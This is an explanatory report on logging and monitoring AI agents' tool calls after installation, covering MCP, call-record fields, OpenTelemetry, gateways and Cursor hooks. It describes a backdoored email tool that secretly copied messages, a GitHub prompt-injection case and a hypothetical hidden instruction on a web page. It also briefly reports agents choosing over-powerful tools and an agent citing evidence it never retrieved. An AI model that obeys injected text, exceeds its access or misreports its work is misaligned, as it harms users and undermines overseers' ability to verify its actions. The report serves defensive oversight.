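# Logging and monitoring the tool calls of AI agents after installation

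## How an AI agent calls a tool and what a log of calls is

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works on a task by calling tools. A tool is a function outside the model that reads data or changes something, for example by searching a mailbox, querying a database, submitting a form or deleting a file. A tool call is one request by an agent to run one tool with given arguments, together with the result. Logging tool calls means keeping a record of them, and monitoring them means reading that record, or running a program over it, and acting on what is found.

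Many tools get only one check, the installation review. Someone reads the tool's description, considers the permissions it needs, perhaps tries it out, and then enables it. At that point no agent in the organisation has used the tool for real work, so the reviewer can only judge what it might do. The tool then stays on until somebody removes it, even if the original approval no longer makes sense, and its calls become the most direct evidence of what agents do with it.

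### One call from start to end

A language model calls a tool by outputting a structured request, which ordinary software then carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Calls can be logged because each one has to pass through a program that can record it. The program closest to the model is the agent client, which runs the model, shows it the available tools and passes its calls on.

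Suppose the AI assistant in Priya's office can access the company calendar. She types a request to invite Sam to a budget review on Thursday at ten.

The client needs a list of tools to show the model, and it gets the calendar entries from a tool server, a program that offers one or more tools to agents. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description, and a schema, which formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. For instance, the calendar tool in Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP servers* takes a title, a start date and an end date; Priya's would also need a list of guests. The client sends these definitions to the model along with her sentence. The model never receives the tool's code, so it can't check whether the description matches what the tool does.

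The model then names a tool and fills in the arguments. Once the client has put the call into the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such messages, the core of it looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_event",
    "arguments": {
      "title": "Budget review",
      "start": "2026-10-15T10:00",
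      "guests": ["sam@example.com"]
    }
  }
}
```

A real request also carries the protocol version, a statement of what the client can do and, normally, the client's name.

At this point the calendar hasn't changed, and the client can still drop the request. The MCP specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations" at this stage. It uses the word SHOULD, which in technical standards marks a recommendation rather than a requirement (MUST), and it lets the client's developers choose the form of the interaction. In the simplest arrangement, the client shows Priya the title, time and guest, and she clicks to allow the call.

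Approving every call by hand is tedious, so clients also offer standing approvals, which are rules that let an agent make a class of calls without asking each time. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the permission dialog includes the option "Yes, don't ask again". The effect of this option depends on the type of tool, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. Developers can also write standing approvals into settings. OpenAI's platform requests approval by default before any data goes to a remote MCP server, but developers can turn this off. OpenAI's own sample code does so for a server that searches public documentation, which seems sensible. Some standing approvals are built into the product. For example, Anthropic's agent software can read files inside the working directory without a rule from the user.

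Once the call is approved, the client sends it to the tool server, which creates the event and sends Sam the invitation. The server then returns a result, or an error if something went wrong. MCP has two kinds of error. A protocol error means that the request was faulty, for example because no tool of that name exists. A tool execution error means that the tool failed while handling the request, for example because the date is in the past. The client should pass this second kind to the model so that the model can correct the arguments and try again. If the server needs more information first, such as which of two Sams Priya meant, it returns a request for input. The client then sends the whole call again with the answer attached and a new identifier, so a count of raw requests would include two for a single invitation.

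Finally, the client gives the result to the model, which either writes a reply to Priya or calls another tool. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes essentially the same loop without mentioning MCP. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, receives a call, runs the code, sends back the output, and receives either an answer or more calls. The guide advises developers to assume that one response may contain several calls. To act on Priya's single sentence, the agent might look up Sam's address, check when he is free, find a room and only then send the invitation. At the end, Priya reads the model's summary, which can omit a call or describe it incorrectly. A log that the client writes as it sends each request does not depend on that summary.

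### MCP, gateways, and the calls that bypass both

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. In December 2025, it donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. Before MCP, developers often had to write a custom connector for each data source. With MCP, a calendar company writes one tool server, and any client that follows the standard can list and call the server's tools. A server may run on the user's machine or on a remote one. MCP's *Architecture overview* calls the AI application the "host", which creates one "client" for each server it connects to. In this report, "agent client" means the host together with those connections.

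The protocol has spread widely. Its main development kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the July announcement of a new version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds can download the same kit repeatedly, so the figure is a poor guide to how many calls agents make.

An organisation with many clients and many servers can route calls through a gateway, a program that can record, allow or refuse each one. The July 2026 version makes this easier by requiring HTTP requests to carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can route and count calls without opening the message body. The arguments mostly stay in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can record a call to `create_event` but usually not whom the agent invited. Tool servers that run locally commonly exchange messages with the client directly, as two processes on one machine, and a gateway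 on the network carries none of that traffic.

A larger gap exists because agents do much of their work without MCP. Anthropic publishes definitions for tools that run shell commands, edit files, and control a desktop or a browser, and the developer's application runs these tools. Other tools, such as web search and a code sandbox, run on Anthropic's servers, where a single request from the application can trigger several searches before any response comes back. The response lists what ran, so the application can log it, but usually only after the tools have run.

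An agent with a shell could create Priya's invitation by sending one command straight to the calendar's web interface, and an agent with a browser could click through the form on the calendar page as a person would. Sam would receive the same invitation each time, but the MCP log would have no entry for it because it records only MCP calls. Someone who reads that log as a record of everything the agent did will miss what it did through the shell, which is often its most powerful tool.

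### Traces, counts and audit trails

People use "log" for at least three different records of tool calls, which are easiest to tell apart by what a reader can learn from each.

Developers use a debugging trace to find out why a particular run went the way it did. The trace records each step of one task, including the model's outputs, the calls, the errors and the time each step took. If Sam's invitation was mistakenly set for ten in the evening, the trace may show that the model left out the time zone. Developers keep traces for their own use. They often record only a sample of runs, change the format when it suits them, and delete old traces to save space, all of which is fine for finding bugs.

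The Logging feature in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) let servers send messages to clients for debugging and monitoring. Despite its name, it did not guarantee a record of tool calls, because each server's developer chose what the messages reported. The maintainers deprecated it in July 2026 and now direct new projects to the standard error stream or to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting this kind of data.

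A usage count is the number of times agents call a tool, such as 340 calls to the calendar tool in September and none to the room-booking tool. Counts are easy to collect because a gateway can produce them from headers alone, and they help people notice when a tool is used more than expected. They don't show what any of the 340 calls did or who wanted them. One action can also take more than one request, so the count may exceed the number of actions.

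An audit trail is a set of call records (a call record is the log entry for one tool call) that the organisation keeps complete, in order and protected from alteration, so that they can serve as convincing evidence, even to someone who doubts it, of what the agent did, when, and on whose authority. For example, four months after the budget review, Sam's manager may ask who put him in a room with an outside supplier, and whether anybody approved it. By then the trace is probably gone, and the count shows only that there were calls that day.

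Completeness matters most when a log is used to show that something did not happen. A trace that covers one run in ten can prove that an agent emailed a customer list to an outside address if that run was sampled, but it can't rule out such an email in the runs it left out. After an incident, people often want to establish that the agent never sent one, which requires a record that would have contained the call if it had been made.

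MCP does not produce an audit trail automatically. The specification's security advice to clients ends with "Log tool usage for audit purposes", but this is again a SHOULD, so a client can implement MCP correctly and keep no log. The specification also doesn't list what to record. OpenAI's interface returns an item for each MCP call with the tool's name, the server's label, the arguments, the output, any error, and a field for the identifier of an approval request. That field is empty in the published example, a call to a tool that rolls dice. Using these items as evidence still requires deciding which fields to keep and how to protect them.

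### Forgotten tools and unsupervised calls

Two things that an installation review cannot catch are worth looking for in the record.

A forgotten tool is an enabled tool that nobody can now say they enabled or still need. An unsupervised call is a tool call that nobody individually approved or was present to see. "Forgotten" describes a tool and what people know about it, while "unsupervised" describes a single call, and either can occur without the other. People tend to confuse the two because both suggest an agent working with nobody paying attention.

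Suppose a colleague of Priya's connected the assistant to a currency conversion service last year and has since left the company. Nobody else knew about it. Priya asks for the budget in euros, the client shows her a dialog naming the conversion tool, she clicks to allow the call, and she watches the figures appear. The call was fully supervised, but the tool is still forgotten, because Priya had never heard of it before the dialog appeared and no one is responsible for it. That would change if she decided she needed the service and took responsibility for it, which is more than allowing one call.

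The calendar tool is the opposite case. The whole office knows it, and the office manager, who enabled it, uses it every day and knows what it is for. At two in the morning, a scheduled job has the assistant tidy up the coming week. The assistant has standing approval to change the calendar, so it moves eleven meetings and sends out the notices without anyone seeing the calls.

If a standing approval lets a call through while Priya is watching the screen, the call is supervised even though she clicked nothing. A call she approves individually is also supervised, even if she goes to lunch before it runs. It is harder to establish whether a person in front of a screen is actually looking at it, and a log can give only indirect evidence.

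A call record doesn't show whether a tool has been forgotten, so somebody has to ask people about the tool. Finding out what ran overnight requires the log, because even a complete list of tools, with a named person responsible for each, doesn't show calls. A forgotten tool can also run unattended. If the departed colleague also left behind a standing approval for the currency service, and a nightly job calls it to update the budget, the service could start returning wrong rates and it would be no one's job to notice.

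## Why an approval given at installation goes out of date

At installation, a reviewer can find out who published a tool, read its code if it is public, note the exact version and see which permissions it requests. These checks catch real problems. OSV's *MAL-2026-11472* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes the package `mcp-server-boilerplate`, which had nothing to do with MCP despite its name. Its code collected the email address of whoever installed it. A reviewer who read that code could have discovered this before enabling the package.

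The same reviewer can't know how agents will use the tool. When the manager of Priya's office enabled the calendar tool, it was clear that it creates events and sends invitations. But nobody could have known whether agents would call it five times a week or five hundred, what people would write in the event descriptions, or which model would fill in the arguments a year later.

An approval that was right at installation can become wrong later for any of five reasons: the tool changes, its permissions grow, somebody adds another tool that makes the first one riskier, the model or its instructions change, or the person who approved the tool leaves or forgets about it.

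### The tool's code or description changes

A review covers one version of a tool, and the maintainer can publish another the next day. If the tool server runs on the user's machine, the new code arrives when someone updates it, or automatically if the client's settings specify the newest version. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives an example of a typical installation in which the command specifies the "latest" version of a browser tool. If the server is remote, its operator can change the code without anyone in the office installing anything.

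An update made `postmark-mcp`, a package that let agents send email through the commercial service Postmark, malicious. A developer uploaded the package to npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code, on 15 September 2025. Version 1.0.16 followed two days later, with one added line that sent a hidden copy (BCC) of every email to an outside address, according to The Hacker News' *First malicious MCP server found* (2025). Koi, the security company that discovered the change, reported that the earlier versions had worked as they should. Postmark confirmed that the backdoor appeared in 1.0.16, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) lists the same version.

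A reviewer who read the code of version 1.0.15 would have found no backdoor, because it hadn't been added yet. Checking the publisher might have worked better, because Postmark had never put its MCP server on npm, and the package copied the name and code of the real one on GitHub. But the uploader was a software engineer who used his real name and had a history of legitimate projects, so a reviewer who looked him up would probably have been reassured.

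The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi put the downloads at 1,500 a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were losing a total of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, though it admitted this was guesswork. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. The case is good evidence that an update can undo a correct review. Koi also warned that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns harmful, but according to the published dates this one was legitimate for two days, so it is poor evidence that attackers spend months earning trust first.

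The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this did not remove the copies people had already installed. Agents using those copies received no sign of a problem, because each email went out and the server reported success. A log of the tool calls would also have looked normal, because the server added the extra recipient after the client had sent its arguments. Koi and Postmark both told users to search their email logs instead.

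Changes to a tool's description matter as well, because the model reads that description to decide when and how to call the tool. Suppose the calendar company, meaning to be helpful, adds the sentence "Always include the notes from the previous meeting". The next invitation to an outside supplier could then contain the office's internal notes, even though the code has not changed since the review. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, includes tools that change their behaviour after the initial audit. The paper notes that MCP does not require a cryptographic check of who runs a server or whether its content has changed.

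### Permissions accumulate

People add a permission when a task fails without it but seldom remove it when the task is done, because an unneeded permission causes no error message.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes the pressure to widen an agent's access, using the example of a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting site GitHub. A user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository (one project's store of code), which takes two read-only tools. The user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository. To avoid extending the access each time, the user can give the agent a broad access token. The token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. The next summary of open issues then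 runs with all of that access, even though whoever approved the assistant for summaries never considered it.

Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures on how rarely people limit access to the minimum needed. Neither figure is about AI agents, and both need some explanation.

Parkinson and colleagues report that identities in cloud systems (accounts belonging to people or software) use only 1% of the permissions they hold. They took the figure from a Microsoft blog post (2023), and it originally comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which draws on more than 500 risk assessments. Microsoft was selling a product that finds unused permissions, and the report ends with an invitation to try it. The percentage is also low partly because the cloud platforms offered over 40,000 permissions and more than half of the identities had all of them, so an administrator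 who used 400 different permissions would still be at 1%. A year later, Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) put the share at 2% of 51,000 permissions. People clearly grant far more permissions than are used, but the exact percentage is a weak measure of the danger.

The other figure is that 99.8% of 447,238 GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. It comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022). A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test new code. GitHub gave every workflow write access by default, and the researchers counted all of them as over-privileged except the roughly 900 that contained the setting that changes this. That may be too harsh, since they had deliberately looked for repositories in which workflows make changes, and some of those workflows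 presumably needed write access.

The GitHub figure reflects defaults that nobody changed, which is a different problem from permissions that accumulate over time. It is still relevant to installation reviews, because people often accept a default when they install something and never look at it again. Neither figure can show how fast an agent's permissions grow after installation.

### Somebody adds another tool

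Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Parkinson and colleagues describe a case that the security company Invariant Labs reported in May 2025. A malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The attack required access to private data, exposure to text from an outsider, and a way to send information out. Simon Willison, a software developer, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

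In the GitHub case one tool server supplied all three, so a careful reviewer might have spotted the problem at installation. The problem is harder to spot when the three are added separately. Suppose Priya's office has approved a tool that reads budget files and a calendar tool that can invite outside guests. Six months later someone adds a tool that reads web pages, which seems harmless because it can't change anything. The agent could now read a supplier's page containing a hidden instruction to copy the budget figures into an invitation and send it to the supplier. Adding the new tool made the approvals of the two older tools out of date, even though neither had changed.

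The number of combinations grows quickly. Adding an eleventh tool to an office that has ten creates 45 new groups of three. Nobody has to review each group, because it is enough to label each tool by which of the three ingredients it supplies and check whether any agent has all three. Parkinson and colleagues propose such a check. Their labels cover everything the agent has had access to in a session, because what it has read stays in its context even after someone removes the tool.

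A study by Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gives an idea of what people are adding. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and used a language model to discard entries that were not real servers. This left 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026. The model then sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Human checkers agreed with this sorting 81% of the time.

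Over the sixteen months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. A browser tool is especially likely to complete a dangerous combination because it lets the agent both read pages that strangers wrote and send data out.

New tools are also becoming easier to make. Among newly created servers, the share with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for labels that coding agents leave behind, such as a co-author line in the code's history. This method misses unlabelled help, and more consistent labelling could explain part of the rise. AI help doesn't make a server unsafe, but an office will probably end up with more tools if writing one takes an afternoon.

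A major limitation, which Stein also states, is that the study counts downloads and doesn't measure whether agents ever call the tools. "Usage" in its headline finding means installation. Download figures were available for only 3,854 of the servers, and each download of a server counted as one use of every tool on it. A developer who installs a server with ten action tools and tries it only once therefore adds ten uses to the total. Stein warns that the numbers may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The study also took a single snapshot of each server, so it can't show how often tools change after people approve them.

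### The model or its instructions change

Replacing an agent's model can change what the agent does with the same tools and permissions, because the model chooses which tools to call. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of eleven agents in 544 scenarios, all of which the agents could have handled with a less powerful tool. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases, and the other five did so in 30% or less. An office that switches models could therefore find its agent using powerful tools noticeably more or less often. This is an inference from differences between agents, and an office would need logs from before and after a switch to measure the effect on its own agent.

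An approval can also go out of date when the assistant gets a better model. Suppose the old model could make one calendar change at a time but failed at anything longer. A standing approval to edit the calendar was then fairly safe, whether or not the reviewer realised why. Under the same approval, a stronger model can rearrange the whole week in one go, including meetings that people had spent days agreeing on.

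The vendor of a hosted assistant can replace the model behind it at a time the office didn't choose. A new model affects every tool the agent has, so a single update can put dozens of approvals in doubt. Stein makes a similar point on a larger scale, noting that a flaw in one widely used model reaches every agent that runs on it.

An approval can also go out of date when someone edits the assistant's instructions, which is easy to do. If the instructions change from "suggest new times for meetings that clash" to "resolve meetings that clash", the assistant will start moving meetings by itself, even though the tool, its version, its permissions and the model haven't changed. Few people would think to repeat an installation review after editing one line.

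### The person who approved it leaves or forgets

Sometimes the software stays the same but the organisation forgets why it was approved. The colleague who connected the currency conversion service in Priya's office may have decided that it was acceptable as long as it received only round totals. If nobody wrote that down, a successor who finds full invoices going to the service can't tell that this breaks the original terms. Even an approver who stays is unlikely to remember what they had in mind for the ninth tool if they have approved thirty in two years. A tool register, which lists the owner, purpose, approval date and expiry date of each enabled tool, can preserve such terms if people fill it in properly.

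Cloud accounts offer a rough comparison. Microsoft's 2023 report found that over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the last 90 days, and the company advised customers to adjust permissions whenever an employee joins, leaves or changes roles. The report also found that more than 80% of software accounts were inactive. Elsewhere, Microsoft puts that share at 40% and adds that inactive software accounts do not get the same monitoring as active ones. Because the two figures are so far apart, the safest conclusion is that unused accounts are common.

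A forgotten tool that a nightly job still calls keeps running, while an unused account does nothing until an attacker finds it.

### What pinned versions, narrow permissions and sandboxes can do

Most of these problems arguably call for a better installation. Pinning fixes a tool to one exact version, so updates no longer arrive automatically. Narrow permissions let an agent do only what its task requires. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Together, these measures can keep a single review valid for much longer, though each addresses different causes.

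| Why the approval goes out of date | Pinned version | Narrow permissions | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool changes | Prevents it for local code | Limit the damage | Limits the damage |
| Permissions accumulate | No effect | Prevent it while people keep to them | Sets an outer limit |
| Somebody adds another tool | No effect | Can remove an ingredient | Can block the way out |
| The model or its instructions change | No effect | Limit the damage | Limits the damage |
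| The approver leaves or forgets | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Of pinning, narrow permissions and sandboxing, only pinning would have stopped the hidden copying in `postmark-mcp`. An office that stayed on version 1.0.15 would never have run the added line. Narrow permissions would not have helped, because the line needed only permission to send email. A sandbox would not have helped either, because it would have had to let the tool reach Postmark's servers, and the hidden copy went out through those servers to an added recipient.

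The strictest form of pinning refers to code by its hash, a fingerprint that changes if the code changes. Koishybayev and colleagues found that only about 1% of references to third-party components in GitHub workflows used a hash. They also showed that a component pinned by hash can load a second component that isn't pinned, so the code that runs can still change.

Staying on an old version also means missing security fixes. In the same study, 17.9% of repositories used at least one component with a potential vulnerability because nobody had upgraded it. Most of these flaws were of low or medium severity, but 582 repositories had a serious one. An office that pins its tools therefore has to review each important update after installation.

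With a remote server, there is no local code to pin. An office can at most store a fingerprint of the tool descriptions and ask for a new approval when they change. Shen and colleagues recommend cryptographic signatures for this purpose. Neither measure would reveal a change in the code on the operator's machine if the descriptions stayed the same.

Narrow permissions are the best answer to accumulation and risky combinations. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a token limited to reading one repository would have prevented the GitHub attack. But the user's next task needs more access, and people tend to approve broad access so they can get on with their work. Parkinson and colleagues propose access that expires automatically, in their example after 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. So far this is a concept supported by a small simulation, and they leave open how well it would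 work in practice.

These measures are nearly enough for some tools. A unit converter that is pinned to one version and has no access to files or the network can probably run for years on one review, and studying its calls would be of little use. An email tool or a browser can't be isolated this way, because it is only useful if it can reach other people and systems.

None of the three measures helps when the approver leaves, and pinning can make the departure more harmful. A pinned tool stays on its old version until somebody decides to update it. If a security fix comes out after the approver has gone, the office may keep running the flawed version because nobody knows the decision is now theirs.

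## What to record for each call, and where to record it

An email tool, a calendar or a browser needs a log, but a pinned unit converter with no network access hardly does. Whoever sets up the log has to choose which facts to keep about each call and which program should record them. It helps to record more fields than seem necessary at the start, because nobody can add a missing field to past records.

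### The fields of a call record

Each field is there because somebody may need to answer a particular question months later.

| Field | Question |
|---|---|
| Time sent and time returned | When did the agent make the call, and how long did it take? |
| Tool and server | Which tool ran, and whose server offered it? |
| Version and fingerprint of the tool's definition | Did the model read the same description that the reviewer approved? |
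| Agent and session | Which agent made the call, and what else did it do in the same run? |
| Person or schedule that started the session | For whom was the agent working? |
| Credential | Whose permissions did the call use? |
| Arguments | What exactly did the agent ask the tool to do? |
| Result, or its hash | What came back? |
| Approval | Did a person allow this call, or did a standing approval let it through? |
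| Error status | Did the call work? |
| Parent call | Which earlier call led to this one? |

The log needs the server's name as well as the tool's, because two servers can offer tools with the same name. Red Hat, the enterprise software company, warns in a guide to MCP security that a malicious server can reuse another tool's name to divert an agent's calls.

Each record should have one field for the credential, which is the token or account the call uses, and another for the person who started the session. If a nightly job that tidies the calendar runs on the office manager's token, the credential identifies the office manager, even though they didn't start the job. The record should hold a label for the token, never the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could use the token.

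The fingerprint is a hash of the tool's name, description and schema as the client received them. The log can also store a hash in place of a result that is too long to keep. The hash lets a reader confirm that a copy of the result is genuine, but the result can't be recovered from the hash if no copy survives.

Suppose Priya's assistant handed the budget review to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts for one job. A complete record of the invitation could look like this:

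```json
{
  "record_id": "rec-58213",
  "time_sent": "2026-10-12T08:14:31.204Z",
  "time_returned": "2026-10-12T08:14:32.011Z",
  "server": "calendar.example.com",
  "server_version": "3.2.0",
  "tool": "create_event",
  "definition_sha256": "7c1d0f5e9a3b42c886d1e4f07ab95c3d21f86e0b4d7a9c53e8f2016bd49a7e35",
  "agent": "scheduling-subagent",
  "model": "example-model-2026-09",
  "session_id": "ses-7f3b",
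  "started_by": { "type": "person", "id": "priya@example.com" },
  "credential_id": "calendar-token-priya-02",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Budget review",
    "start": "2026-10-15T10:00",
    "guests": ["sam@example.com"]
  },
  "result": { "event_id": "evt-8841", "invitations_sent": 1 },
  "approval": {
    "id": "apr-3320",
    "how": "individual",
    "by": "priya@example.com",
    "time": "2026-10-12T08:14:29.870Z"
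  },
  "status": "ok",
  "parent_call": "rec-58209"
}
```

The parent call, `rec-58209`, is the one in which the assistant started the sub-agent.

If Sam's manager asks how Sam ended up in a meeting with an outside supplier, the full record shows that this call invited only Sam, so the supplier's invitation must have come from another call or from a person. Without the arguments, the record shows only that the assistant created an event at 08:14, and any `create_event` call that week could have invited the supplier. The calendar may help, but it usually shows the event as it stands now, after any edits.

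The fingerprint matters when a definition changes. Suppose the calendar company adds its sentence about including the notes from the previous meeting, and Priya's office finds out a month later. If the office logged fingerprints, someone can pick out every call made under the new description and check those invitations for internal notes. Otherwise, the office has to search every invitation since the installation review and can't tell whether the new description prompted the model to attach the notes. The office also has to save the text of each description once, because a changed hash doesn't show what changed.

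If the approval is missing from the log, nobody can tell whether Priya allowed the invitation in a dialog or a standing approval let it through. Existing logs often omit approvals. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study that ran logs of past agent runs through an automatic rule checker. The checker caught most attacks, but it also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs because the logs rarely contained the approvals, and never the times, that would show a risky step was in order.

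Each approval also needs its own identifier. Another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite found that an agent that retries or resumes after a crash can use one person's approval several times. A reader of the log can spot this only if every call records the identifier of the approval it used.

### What OpenTelemetry standardises

The MCP specification recommends logging tool use but does not specify which fields to record. The closest thing to a standard is OpenTelemetry's "semantic conventions", which are agreed names and meanings for fields that make logs from different products compatible. OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, which describes one operation with a start and an end. Spans from the same task share a trace identifier, and each span can include a reference to its parent span.

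OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a tool call as an `execute_tool` span. Software that follows the conventions should record the tool's name and, where available, its description and the call's identifier. The software must also record the error type if the call fails. The arguments and the result are "Opt-In", with a warning that both may contain sensitive information. An office that turns on tracing with the default settings will therefore know that its assistant called `create_event`, but not whom it invited.

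The span definition has no fields for the credential, the approval or the person who started the session. An office can add these under its own field names. It can also compute the fingerprint itself if it has the tool's whole definition, not just its description.

A second set of conventions covers MCP. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains that without them, the agent client and the tool server produce separate, unconnected traces. If both sides follow the conventions, the client sends its trace identifier with the request, and the server's span appears beneath the client's. The identifier is sent in the message's `_meta` field, according to pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026), which documents a software package for this purpose. Each call then produces two spans, so a count of calls should include only the client's spans or only the server's.

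The session identifier in the call record should come from the agent client. The MCP spans can also carry the server's session identifier, but it would be unwise to rely on it. ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない*, a Japanese news report from September, lists among MCP's recent changes a move to stateless operation, in which each request has to make sense by itself.

None of these names is final. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August the repository had no official release and was still labeled "Development". Some names have already changed; version 1.37, for example, replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Greptime, which sells a database for this kind of data, still thinks building on the conventions is a reasonable bet because the core concepts have settled.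 That seems right as long as the office also keeps the original message from the client, so it can fill in a renamed field later.

Support for the conventions varies between products because somebody has to fit them to each agent framework and keep up with its changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says this takes "substantial engineering time" per framework. The project has been testing whether AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the result.

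### Four places to record a call

| Recording point | Can record | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent client | Every tool the client runs, including the shell and local servers; the session, the user and the approval | Other clients; what the server did with the call |
| Gateway | Calls from every client that goes through it, including calls it refused | Shell commands, local servers and calls that take another route |
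| Tool server | Calls from any client, and the actions that followed | All other tools; usually the approval |
| Operating system or network | Programs started, files opened and connections made, whatever caused them | Whether an agent or a person acted; tool names and approvals |

The agent client is the natural place to record an approval, because it both shows the approval dialog and sends the call. Clients provide records either through telemetry, which they send out in a format their developer chose, or through hooks, which run a program of the user's choice at set moments, such as just before a shell command. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, offers hooks, and Claude Code has an equivalent set, according to Elastic's *13 million tool calls*.

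Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex both emit OpenTelemetry data. In *SCARVA*, Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) recorded the calls of agents running in these two clients while the agents assessed security flaws in software. They still had to collect the calls in two ways, from the telemetry store for Codex and from a file that the client writes for Claude Code. They then exported the tool names, arguments, outputs and identifiers in a common format. An office that uses both clients should expect similar work.

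The researchers had a second set of agents compare each assessment with the log. In some cases an agent had cited outside evidence that, according to the log, it never retrieved, so an agent's own list of its calls would be a poor substitute for the client's record.

A gateway requires less work on each machine. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a product, in public preview, that automatically logs every model request and MCP tool call sent through it. The only change to the client is to point it at the gateway. The log includes the identity used for the call and whether the call completed, failed or was refused under a policy. A tool server can't log calls that the gateway refused, because they never reach it. But the gateway doesn't log anything that bypasses it, such as shell commands.

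The tool server carries out each call, so its log is the closest record of the action. Red Hat advises developers to log each call with its parameters, its time and the user or token behind it, along with any calls the server makes to other systems as a result. If `create_event` also causes the server to write to a room-booking system, only the server's log is likely to show the connection. But that log doesn't directly show what happened on the client's side. MEGA's *Tool Execution*, which documents the call log of a business-modelling product, notes that a successful call means the tool succeeded, "not that the response reached the client". The agent may therefore have reported a failure to its user, or tried again, after a call the server logged as a success.

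A remote tool server is also a web server, and web servers normally keep an access log. It is tempting to think that this log is enough. Here is what it might contain for three requests from Priya's assistant:

```
10.0.4.17 [12/Oct/2026:08:14:28] "POST /mcp" 200
10.0.4.17 [12/Oct/2026:08:14:31] "POST /mcp" 200
10.0.4.17 [12/Oct/2026:08:14:40] "POST /mcp" 200
```

The first could be a request for the list of tools, the second the invitation to Sam, and the third a failed attempt to delete another meeting. They look alike because an MCP client sends its requests to the same address and puts the details in the request body, which an access log doesn't normally include. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists 25 kinds of MCP message, and only one, `tools/call`, is a tool call.

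The code 200 means that the web request succeeded, but the tool may still have failed. OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, points out that a failed tool call can come back as a successful response with a field named `isError` set to true. An administrator can add MCP's new tool-name header to the access log, but older clients don't send it, and the log would still lack the guests and the error.

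The operating system and the network are the last resort for recording anything that bypasses the other three places. Security software on a laptop can record that a program called `curl` downloaded a file, even if the agent client keeps no log, but not whether the agent or the developer requested it. Elastic explains that an agent's commands look the same as the developer's own because they run under the developer's account, in programs that the developer started. Much network traffic is also encrypted, which hides the arguments.

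### A worked set-up: hooks in Cursor

Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, wrote a script of about 280 lines to track what coding agents were doing on its employees' computers. The script runs whenever Cursor reaches one of 13 points in an agent's work, such as when a session starts, before and after a shell command or MCP call, when the agent reads or edits a file, and when a sub-agent starts.

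Setting this up on one machine takes five steps:

1. Put the script in a folder whose path contains no spaces. Cursor splits the command at each space, and a script in `/Library/Application Support/` silently never runs.
2. Create a `hooks.json` file that names the script for each event.
3. Restart Cursor, which reads this file only when it starts.
4. Have the agent do something small and check that a new line appears in the log.
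5. Send the log to a central store. Elastic used a program that was already on every machine.

A shortened `hooks.json` with two of the events looks like this:

```json
{
  "version": 1,
  "hooks": {
    "beforeShellExecution": [{ "command": "/opt/agent-log/record.sh" }],
    "afterMCPExecution": [{ "command": "/opt/agent-log/record.sh" }]
  }
}
```

Elastic's deployment system showed success on every machine, but no records arrived because people had left Cursor open instead of restarting it. The company now prompts them to restart it. The fourth step would reveal either problem within a minute.

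At each event, Cursor starts the script and passes it a description in JSON. Before some actions, such as shell commands, Cursor waits for the script to allow or deny the action. Elastic's script always replies "allow" before writing its log line, so a full disk can't hold up a developer. If the script crashes before replying, Cursor goes ahead with the action by default.

Elastic made this choice deliberately, and it is sensible for a first rollout, but it means that a call can run without leaving a record. Cursor has a `failClosed` setting that blocks the action when the hook fails, but that setting alone wouldn't prevent unrecorded calls in Elastic's design, because the script gives permission before it writes anything. A team that wants a record of every call that runs would have to write the log line before giving permission, and accept that logging faults will sometimes stop people's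 work.

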